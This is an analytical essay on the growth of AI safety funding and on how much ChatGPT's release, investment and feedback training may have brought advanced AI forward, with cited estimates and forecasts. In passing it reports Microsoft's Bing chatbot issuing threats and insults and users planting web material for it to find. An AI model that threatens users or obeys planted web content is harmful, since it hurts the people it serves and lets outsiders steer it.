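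Canelakes took that title from the company's own description of the founders' pledge. The founders can change their minds, and the amount depends on the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) appeared less than a month before the stock market debut. The pledge's estimated value then grew by more than $30 billion, although no one pledged more shares, and a bad year for AI stocks could erase that gain.

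Little of this money can have reached researchers yet, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of what they give will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the leading AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match the total Manifund expects from all funders in 2026.

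The expected wealth is already affecting budgets. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly so that the field can use the later money well. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for giving early, citing Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether safety organisations grow large enough in time.

Still, this wealth comes with faster AI development. OpenAI's foundation is rich because investors expect OpenAI to sell a great deal of AI, and the same expectation leads them to fund the chips and researchers that make AI more powerful. The products speed up development as soon as they attract investment, while the donations come years later, once someone sells shares.

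### Whose money it is

Researchers who accept money made from AI may have to investigate the companies that produced it. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped independently investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A group that relied on the OpenAI Foundation for most of its budget would find that kind of work awkward, even if nobody at the foundation complained, because its staff would know who paid them.

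Shares create a subtler conflict of interest than salaries. A donor who plans to give every share away still wants the price to be high, because that leaves more to give. A strict safety law might lower the price, so a donor who sincerely wants AI to go well can still be slow to fund the law's advocates.

The conflict predates ChatGPT, because several of the field's main donors had already invested in an AI company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. The centre, now called Macroscopic, expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, and Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, also funds safety research.

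Some funders have adopted rules to limit their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving said in October that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in the policies their grantees promote.

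Recipients can also protect themselves by having several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how one research group raised its 2025 commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University centre and a fund backed by AI companies. It argues that this variety helps the group stay independent while working with those companies. This seems right as long as the group could keep operating if it lost any one funder.

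The field has had a similar problem for years, depending on one donor rather than one industry. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of Manifund's total for 2025. It says that Good Ventures is a poor fit for some worthwhile grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups, and that many of its best grantees want no more than half their money from a single source. Money from AI fortunes would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz, but its overall independence would depend on how many of the new donors were willing to fund criticism of the companies that made them rich.

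### What the companies pay for directly

Companies started funding outside safety research in the autumn of 2023. On 25 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The timing suggests that political attention played a part. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations as backers alongside the companies. Manifund found no new grants from the fund in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

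OpenAI announced another $10 million that December for outside work on "superalignment", its word for controlling AI much more capable than people. It dissolved its own superalignment team the following May. In 2026 it launched a six-month fellowship that gives outside researchers a stipend and access to its models (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are also among the contributors to the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Nvidia has made the largest offer, computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia sells the chips, so this will cost it less than the same amount in cash.

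Companies probably spend much more on their own safety teams, but outsiders can only guess how much. McAleese estimated about $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese guessed the number of safety researchers at each company, multiplied it by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs.

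That estimate describes the companies as they were around 2023 and must be far too low now. Berger writes that some people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. At $2 million each, a team of twenty would cost more than McAleese's figure for all four companies.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety work. McAleese lists human feedback training among for-profit companies' contributions to safety, but the same training also turned language models into a product. A company that wants to look responsible will prefer a broad definition, which counts all the work that makes its assistant follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Its safety budget is then very large, but it may be tiny if the company counts only research that would be pointless for an ordinary product.

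### How small the field still is

McAleese has estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The field grew by roughly 40% a year, which is fast for a research field but much slower than the recent growth in funding. In 2025 it was smaller than OpenAI had been a year or two earlier, when McAleese counted 1,268 employees there.

In the same count, between five and 20 of OpenAI's employees were safety researchers, or at most about 1.6% of its staff. DeepMind's share was lower, at five to 20 out of 1,722. Anthropic had a much larger share, at ten to 40 out of 164, though it was a tenth of the size of DeepMind. These team sizes are guesses and exclude engineers who do some safety work as part of another job.

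The gap in money was similar. Safety research funding came to about $125 million in 2023, counting the main funds' $80 million and McAleese's estimates for company teams, universities and small donors. That year Microsoft agreed to invest 80 times as much, $10 billion, in OpenAI. The $10 billion would take several years to spend, but it was only one investment in one company.

Both sides of that comparison have grown a great deal. Anthropic's annual revenue of $65 billion, as of August 2026, is about 35 times Manifund's total for all safety funders this year. The ratio is imprecise because revenue is not the same as development spending, and Manifund's total excludes what the companies spend on safety internally. Still, it suggests that safety remains a small fraction of the industry despite the boom in donations. Coefficient Giving also estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to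 reduce climate risk in 2023 as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

### Money or people

There may not be enough people to spend the new money well. 80,000 Hours argued some years ago that a shortage of talent held the field back more than a shortage of funds, since a donor can write a cheque in a day and a researcher takes years to train. McAleese was less sure, and thought that money, talent and leadership all limited the field to some extent. The summer 2023 session of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received 460 applications, accepted about 60 people and cost less than $1 million, so neither applicants nor money can have been very scarce. McAleese guessed that the scarce people were experienced researchers and good leaders who could mentor newcomers or create such a programme.

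MATS now admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, down from 13%, even though it has grown to about 100 places per session. If ChatGPT and its successors brought more people to AI safety, many of them have not been admitted to the program.

Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own work is mainly limited by staff time. It has simplified its procedures so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea. In September it launched Project Tailwind, a search for people willing to found new safety organisations, with initial funding starting at $200,000 and possibly more than $200 million as they grow.

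The OpenAI Foundation has even fewer staff relative to the amount it hopes to give. Manifund found only three named people there working on AI resilience. Grant-makers can also lose staff to one another. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and by November Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from any of its three AI safety calls that year. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano about ChatGPT in 2023, is trying another approach. His Lightcone Commons pays part-time evaluators to advise several donors at once, and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

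Money has been harder to get for less established people in the field. A small programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of grants for individuals, gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to the public records Manifund checked. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled that same year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since filled some of the gap with over 1,200 small grants, almost all made in 2026.

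So newcomers can lack money while established groups lack experienced staff. More funding can relieve the shortage of money in months, and perhaps the shortage of experienced staff in years, if some of today's newcomers become good mentors and managers. In the meantime, the AI companies compete for the same experienced people and can pay far more. Higher salaries at non-profits might bring some of them back, but a researcher who moves from Anthropic's safety team to a charity doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

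Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. MATS, for example, took several years to become one of the field's main sources of new researchers. Its first session, which followed an initial grant of $250,000 in 2019, had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

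## How the products may have brought advanced AI closer

Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, multiplied within a year of ChatGPT's release, and chip sales began rising sharply in mid-2023. However, the computing power that companies used to train their largest models kept growing at about the same rate as it had since 2020, roughly fivefold a year. The pessimistic account therefore has good evidence for its early steps but much weaker evidence for its conclusion that dangerous AI will arrive sooner.

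### Investment and chips

According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI companies fell from about $103 billion in 2022 to $96 billion in 2023, while the part that went to generative AI rose from roughly $3 billion to $25 billion. High interest rates had made investors cautious about technology companies in general. ChatGPT seems to have shifted investment toward generative AI before it increased total investment in AI.

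Some of the 2023 investment was under negotiation before ChatGPT came out. Newspapers reported in October 2022, a month before the release, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. ChatGPT's success may have increased the amount or sped up the signing, but it can't have started the negotiations that led to the $10 billion deal.

The largest technology companies also pay for much AI development out of their own income. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on capital investments in 2022, about the same in 2023, and sharply more in 2024. These totals include Amazon's spending on warehouses, which it was cutting in 2023, so they understate the growth in data centre spending.

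| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private AI investment | $103 billion | $96 billion | Up about 45% |
| Private investment in generative AI | About $3 billion | $25 billion | $34 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About $150 billion | About $150 billion | About $230 billion |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | 10,400 | 12,300 | 15,700 |

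Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, and its quarterly sales figures show more precisely when the change happened. Its data-centre business sold $3.8 billion of products in the quarter before ChatGPT's release, $3.6 billion in the quarter of the release and $4.3 billion in the next one. Sales then more than doubled to $10.3 billion in the quarter from May to July 2023 and reached $18.4 billion two quarters later. Planning, ordering and delivering chips takes months, so the timing fits a response to ChatGPT, to GPT-4 or to both.

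Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the same surge in computing power. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI connects the surge with the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 chip, which would have added a lot of capacity even if demand had been weaker.

### Training runs and the revenue that pays for them

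More chips should eventually lead to larger training runs, which have been the main source of better models. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the computing used to train notable AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. When it repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates, it found growth of 4.1 times a year. For the most advanced language models, growth has been about fivefold a year since 2020, enough to multiply the computing used to train the leading models by about 10,000.

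The release therefore didn't visibly speed up the growth in training compute, but the trend is too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train language models grows by a factor of four to six each year (90% range). After three years, sixfold yearly growth produces more than three times as much computing as fourfold growth. That difference equals about nine months of growth on the central trend, so a shift of a few weeks would not show up.

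A steady trend can also take more and more money to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training before ChatGPT came out, cost more than $100 million. At that growth rate, a comparable leading model would cost about $4 billion three years later and $15 billion after four. Investors seem unlikely to pay such sums for long without seeing customers. The products may therefore have kept the trend from slowing, which would have brought advanced AI closer even though the trend never sped up.

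OpenAI's revenue grew faster than the company had planned. It took in roughly $30 million in 2022. According to a Reuters report in December 2022, OpenAI was telling investors to expect $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2023 it was earning at a rate of about $1.6 billion a year, which put revenue about a year ahead of plan. Model development may not have been a year ahead as well, because investors had been willing to pay for training when revenue was tiny.

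Revenue probably matters more now. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When Todd wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue has roughly kept pace with the rising cost of training, and has recently grown faster. Epoch AI finds that revenue and new funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their computing power faster than the world total has grown. They can do this partly because other companies use most of the world's AI chips. Once the leading laboratories have a much larger share, the growth of their computing power will depend more on how fast factories can make new chips, and rising sales of assistants will do less to speed it up.

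The products' effect can be measured against a world without ChatGPT or a world without any popular AI product, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. If ChatGPT had not launched in November 2022, some other chat product would probably have found a market later, and investment in AI would have been delayed. If no AI product had become popular, that investment might have run out. The second comparison makes the products look far more important, but nobody had much power to bring about that world. Most estimates of lost time use the first comparison.

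### Google, Microsoft and the newcomers

The quickest response came from competition between technology companies. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

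ChatGPT clearly hurried these products to market, but it's harder to show that it sped up the research behind them. Alphabet's capital spending rose only from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. But a company can change direction substantially while its spending stays flat, since moving researchers and chips from other projects to language models costs little extra. Habryka expected much of ChatGPT's effect on Google to be this kind of shift.

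A race can also make companies less careful without making them much faster. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a comment in an online discussion, argues that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little", because few companies are at the frontier and each one puts pressure on the rest. Even a company unconcerned about catastrophe has reasons to delay a product, such as bugs and security holes, but it will take more chances with these if a rival might launch first.

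Several of today's serious AI developers were founded after ChatGPT came out. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and Mistral AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed within months. xAI, now SpaceXAI, owns the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which is in Memphis and has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Not all of this was due to ChatGPT. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and fallen out with its leaders, so he had other reasons to start a rival. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT's release. Other well-funded newcomers, including Inflection AI and Character.AI, were already at work by early 2022.

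More people also went into AI research. Submissions to NeurIPS rose only from about 9,500 in 2020 to 10,400 in 2022, but then grew by 19% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, and reached about 21,600 in 2025. Papers are a crude measure of the number of researchers, since one person can write several and AI tools now make writing them easier. The timing is still suggestive, because someone who switched fields in early 2023 would usually have needed a year or more to produce publishable work. OpenAI roughly doubled in size during 2023, from about 375 employees to 770, though some of the new employees came from other AI companies and so didn't add to the total number of people in the field.

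### From $10 billion to sixteen weeks

In January 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate how much sooner advanced AI might arrive because of these effects. Both were guessing, with almost none of the data above. Their exchange is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter.

Habryka began by equating ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He argued that it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, since investors were also paying for GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex. He also thought it made more sense to ask how much investment had happened earlier than it otherwise would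 have, and how much earlier, than to count the money as new.

Habryka explained that he meant the whole industry. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He supposed that about half of such a total could vary from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. The $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed modest for the most successful AI product so far.

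This removed much of the disagreement. $10 billion was only a 2–5% increase in investment across the whole industry, which Christiano was probably willing to accept. He estimated that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted for a single year. Because ChatGPT also sped up AI in other ways, he estimated that the release as a whole brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks.

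Habryka still thought ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by more than Christiano estimated. He expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment, much of which pays for ordinary applications, so he judged it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, which raised his average estimate. Together these brought him to 8–16 weeks, which he considered "a good bit higher" than Christiano's figure but not enormously far from it. After Reuters reported how fast ChatGPT had grown, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, without giving a new number of weeks.

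Epoch AI's trend provides a rough check on the conversion from money to time. If computing for training grows fivefold a year, and extra money raises it permanently by a fraction s, developers reach any given level of computing earlier by

52 × ln(1 + s) / ln 5 weeks

where ln is the natural logarithm. An increase of 2% gives 0.6 weeks and an increase of 5% gives 1.6, close to Christiano's one or two. Multiplying the increase by Habryka's three to five gives between 6% and 25%, or about two to seven weeks. The rest of his 8–16 weeks must come from the small chance of a drastic change in the race, which is the part that investment data can say least about. The formula ignores better algorithms and the extra researchers that money can hire, so it is a check on the arithmetic and no more.

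The actual figures for 2023 are roughly in line with these guesses. Private investment was $96 billion, close to Habryka's $100 billion. His guess for the large companies was probably too high. One commenter who suspected this calculated that four firms investing $50 billion each would each have to hire about 55,000 people, and guessed that the four would spend about $50 billion in total. A smaller total would make ChatGPT's $10 billion a larger share of it. But even if ChatGPT caused the entire $22 billion rise in generative AI investment, that would be between 4% and 11% of Habryka's total, or roughly one and a half to three and a half weeks by the formula.

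Neither man counted the much larger boom of 2024 and later, when capital spending on AI began climbing towards $1 trillion a year. If ChatGPT caused that boom and nothing else would have, both figures are far too low. But if GPT-4 would have started the same boom anyway, ChatGPT brought everything forward by at most about fifteen weeks, which is near the top of Habryka's range.

Christiano also objected that if every important event in AI got as much credit as ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He partly withdrew this objection after noticing that it is the variances that add up, not the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes, each pushing investment up or down by $10 billion, produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion, because the ups and downs partly cancel. So ChatGPT could have a $10 billion effect alongside many other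 causes of the same size.

### Estimates of other things

Other people have estimated the time lost to AI companies' decisions at anywhere from days to years. The estimates differ mostly because people imagined different parts of history not happening.

| What the estimate removes | Whose guess | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
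| ChatGPT's release | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Anthropic's existence | A critic of the company, 2023 | 3–5 months |
| OpenAI's bets on scaling up GPT-2 and on human feedback | A critic of OpenAI, 2023 | 3–7 years |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless. Adding them would also be wrong, because ChatGPT's release was one result of OpenAI's earlier bets.

Christiano's estimate of his own effect covers his work on both feedback training and early language models. He guessed that he was among the top 100 people speeding up AI progress in that period, but not the top ten, and that he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, a 0.3% speedup is a little over four days.

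The critic of Anthropic argued that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later if it had not felt a rival close behind. An opponent objected that releasing a product some months earlier is very different from reaching human-level AI that many months earlier, because researchers would have kept working on the next model anyway and the most important companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The critic answered that the effects compound, so human-level AI would have been delayed at least as long as the products. But if every later step was going to happen anyway, moving them all forward by three months moves the last one forward by only three months. The opponent's argument seems stronger, although neither side had evidence about when OpenAI would otherwise have released the products.

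The guess of three to seven years is for how much later something like ChatGPT would have appeared if OpenAI had not turned GPT-2 into GPT-3 and invested in human feedback. Its author thought few organisations could have made those bets and fewer still would have, but was not very confident in the figure. Even if the guess is right, human-level AI would not necessarily have been delayed by the same amount. The author described two deliberately simplified worlds. In one, human-level AI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, and OpenAI's bets only show people earlier what is coming. In the other, it arrives after researchers have had a certain series of ideas, so having one of them years early brings human-level AI forward by years.

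Epoch AI's finding that scale has dominated recent progress gives some support to the first world, but somebody still had to think of paying for that scale. Companies that started later would also have made up part of the delay. Computing per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, so a company starting seven years later could buy around 16 times as much for the same price. However, that gain equals less than two years of growth in the computing used for training runs, and the AI boom itself helped to pay for the better chips. OpenAI's early bets may therefore have brought advanced AI closer by far more than the release of ChatGPT did, but how much closer depends on a theory of AI progress that nobody can yet confirm.

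### What feedback training contributed

Habryka gave half of the credit to human feedback training. If that share also applies to his time estimate, the method accounts for at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano's share would be much smaller, partly because he thought someone would have developed the method anyway once it became commercially important.

Habryka's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the closest thing to an experiment available. He predicted that more training on example conversations would not be enough to stop its threats and insults, and that Microsoft would have to adopt training on human feedback. He offered to bet that without it the chatbot's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

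One commenter blamed careless training instead, pointing out that Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, which earlier models trained without a reward model did not do. The chatbot could also search the web, and some users planted material for it to find. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time. Microsoft first responded, in February 2023, by limiting conversations to five questions. The limit made the chatbot less useful, but Microsoft kept it on the market, which counts against the claim that such a product could not survive commercially.

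Another commenter suggested that the reward model might add little to a chatbot's good answers but do much more to prevent terrible ones, which would fit both men's evidence. As Christiano said, direct comparisons of OpenAI's models had shown real but modest gains, but these used ordinary tasks. A large company deciding whether to launch worries most about the worst thing its chatbot might say to a journalist. On this view, feedback training did less to make ChatGPT impressive than to make Google and Microsoft willing to offer something similar.

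Feedback training may also have encouraged the earlier scaling of language models. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, have recalled that one reason for building larger language models was to have models capable enough for human feedback to work on. Christiano thought the best case against safety researchers' influence was their help with training language models, not the feedback method. If the method was a motive for scaling, the two are harder to separate than he suggested. Counting that motive would add to the harm from OpenAI's bets in 2019 and 2020, but not to the harm from releasing ChatGPT.

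Nobody seems to have estimated the share due to AI feedback. It played no part in ChatGPT's launch and, judging by the savings, probably had little effect on the largest models afterwards. Anthropic's researchers used about 183,000 AI comparisons for their first constitutional AI model. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 per human comparison, the same number from people would have cost between $183,000 and $1.8 million. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the $100 million or more that GPT-4 cost. A saving of that size would hardly change a leading company's plans, although faster labelling lets researchers try more ideas in a month.

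AI feedback could matter much more to a small developer adapting someone else's model than to a leading developer. It probably increased the number of chat assistants more than it improved the best ones. The extra assistants add price competition but don't necessarily bring human-level AI closer.

Both methods may have had their larger effect later and indirectly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's index of model ability have risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models. Companies train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, so that reward doesn't come from human or AI preferences. But the practice of improving language models with rewards, and much of the experience needed to do it, came from feedback training.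 No one knows how much sooner this made reasoning models possible.

### What experts expected

Surveys show that AI researchers expected advanced AI much sooner in 2023 than in 2022. The research group AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers in 2016 gave an even chance of this by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer 2022 survey of 738 researchers, months before ChatGPT, and 2047 in the October 2023 survey of 2,778.

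The researchers' predicted date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one. If this reflected a real change in when such AI would arrive, the time lost would be about 40 times Habryka's highest figure. Much more likely, most of the researchers had learned something about how good language models already were. Some may also have expected the new investment to speed up progress, but the survey did not separate the two reasons.

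Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the full automation of every occupation, the 2023 answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. That is 69 years later than their answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task, though the two milestones should logically be close together. Researchers who are this unsure of the date can move it by a decade after one impressive demonstration.

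Other forecasters had revised their views before ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the typical forecast for the arrival of a weak form of general AI moved about a decade earlier in the spring of 2022, after Google and others announced new language and image models. People who followed the field closely were learning from research announcements. This supports Christiano's claim that ChatGPT had its effect because the public had underestimated what the models could already do. The survey suggests that many AI researchers had underestimated them too.

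Changed expectations can help bring advanced AI closer, because an executive who comes to expect human-level AI sooner has a reason to spend more on building it first. Surveys can show that this belief spread quickly in 2023, but spending figures better show how people acted on it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and faulted it for missing the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research (METR, 2026). METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its models, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

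METR published its own assessment of research at Anthropic that November. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the old one. Including other companies' models in the trend lowers the figure to 1.4 times, which could be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals in 2025. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the public version, so outsiders can check only part of the findings.

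On its own, such a feedback loop would at most preserve a lead of a few weeks gained in 2023. If ChatGPT caused developers to reach every stage of progress four weeks sooner, they would also get AI research assistants, and the improvements that followed from them, four weeks sooner. As long as the speed of research depends only on the stage already reached, developers would stay exactly four weeks ahead of where they would otherwise have been, however fast the later stages go. Part of the lead would disappear if progress also depends on things with their own schedule, such as a gigawatt data centre that takes about two years to build. The lead would grow only if the release lastingly increased the rate of progress, for example by keeping more companies or more money in the race.

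AI now advances more in four weeks than it used to. If progress is twice as fast, a four-week lead represents as much progress as an eight-week lead once did.

The current acceleration could also soon matter more than any effect ChatGPT's release had in 2023. A company working at twice its former pace gains a week on its old schedule every week, so it would gain Habryka's 16 weeks in 16 weeks. If the true rate is 1.3 times the former pace, that would take about a year.

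Popular products may also have contributed to this acceleration, but in a different way than Habryka had in mind. The AI that now helps Anthropic's researchers write and test code is closely related to the assistants the company sells to programmers, and revenue from those sales has given Anthropic the money and a strong reason to improve them. METR found that AI still mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. If that changes, commercial demand for coding assistants in 2025 and 2026 may have shortened timelines more than the launch of a free chatbot in 2022.

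## Whether the alarm would have come anyway

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch, a safety researcher who had helped found the Survival and Flourishing Fund, credited OpenAI with lowering the risk of human extinction. He argued that it had done so mainly by releasing products in a "helpful-yet-fallible" form. People could use a chat assistant, see it make mistakes, and discuss AI in concrete terms. But if another product would have alarmed people soon afterwards, OpenAI deserves little of that credit and somewhat less of the blame for the investment boom.

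Critch had signed the pause letter early, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%. He wanted regulators to bar Microsoft from training large models because he thought it had released AI recklessly. But he thought OpenAI received too much criticism because its public products and statements made it an easy target. He called this "shooting the messenger" and feared that other companies would learn to be less open.

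One commenter replied that Microsoft could release its chatbot only because OpenAI had chosen to work with it, so it was odd to praise OpenAI and sanction Microsoft. Another thought Critch had the messenger problem backwards, since he was thanking OpenAI for a warning about a danger it had helped to create.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

Three months earlier, OpenAI had argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each, so that the world would not have only one chance to get the most dangerous one right. It said a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes would still do little damage. OpenAI added that it would change its plans significantly if the harm from releases, such as speeding up an unsafe race, outweighed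 the benefits.

The company restated this view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, so it treated GPT-2, its 2019 language model, more cautiously than the model's abilities seemed to require. It now expected a continuous series of systems, each helping developers make the next one safe. It called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" because people who expected a jump saw harm in it, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

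Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over several months, which shows that a company can release a model both gradually and very cautiously. The post obscures this by contrasting the two approaches.

The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that the argument for gradual release does not support the speed OpenAI chose. A company that wanted society to adapt would wait to release each new model until people had adjusted to the last one and researchers had learned what they could from it. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4 followed five weeks after that.

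Alexander tried to build a better defence. If a careful company is two years ahead of careless rivals, it can slow down for two years at some point without losing control of the pace. The best time is just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers can learn the most from the models, so the company should hurry until then. Alexander doubted that anyone had such a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, and small startups had done the same with its image generator. The plan also depends on the company slowing down later, when its products will be most profitable.

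OpenAI has since moved towards the version of gradual release that Alexander described. In September 2026 Altman supported "pacing" AI development and said that shifting focus to safety would be worth the trade-offs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposes an organisation to help the world act together, including by slowing the most advanced development when safety work needs to catch up.

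### Good effects and counterfactual gains

The main objection to Critch's claim, which a commenter passed on from a private discussion, is that something would eventually have frightened the public even if OpenAI had not released GPT-4 and weaker competition had slowed AI down. The alarm would have come later, but perhaps at the same stage of AI progress, leaving just as much time to respond. The objector concluded that the public alarm was plausibly not a counterfactual gain, while the race between companies was definitely a counterfactual harm.

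If a release brings the alarm forward by *a* weeks and dangerous AI forward by *t* weeks, the time between the two grows by *a* − *t* weeks. The objection assumes that *a* and *t* are equal. If *a* is larger, people have *t* fewer weeks before dangerous AI but more weeks in which they know about the danger. With GPT-4 as the substitute, *a* is about 15 weeks, which is longer than Christiano's estimate of the time lost and near the top of Habryka's.

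The objection also weakens the case for the harms more than the case for the benefits. If some other product would have frightened the public, it would presumably have excited investors too. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* argues that competitors would have tried to catch up whenever someone released an equivalent AI. A commenter on Critch's post thought the hype and funding were bound to come eventually, and that it was better to have them early, while there was more time to rein them in.

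Another commenter answered that most of the new money went into making AI more capable, not safer. That is true, but it would probably have been true after a Google launch as well. ChatGPT deserves full blame for the race and no credit for the alarm only if OpenAI's launch provoked competitors more than a rival's launch would have. It may have done so in the contest between Google and Microsoft, since Microsoft could use OpenAI's models to compete with Google. But Microsoft might well have rushed to answer a popular Google chatbot too.

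### The likely substitutes

Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have been the most obvious candidate to raise the alarm, and it is the one Christiano had in mind. But if ChatGPT owed much of its success to its format and easy access, as he thought, GPT-4 might have started among developers and attracted as little attention at first as text-davinci-003 did. OpenAI would not yet have learned how much people liked a free chatbot. The fifteen weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are therefore closer to a minimum delay than a best guess.

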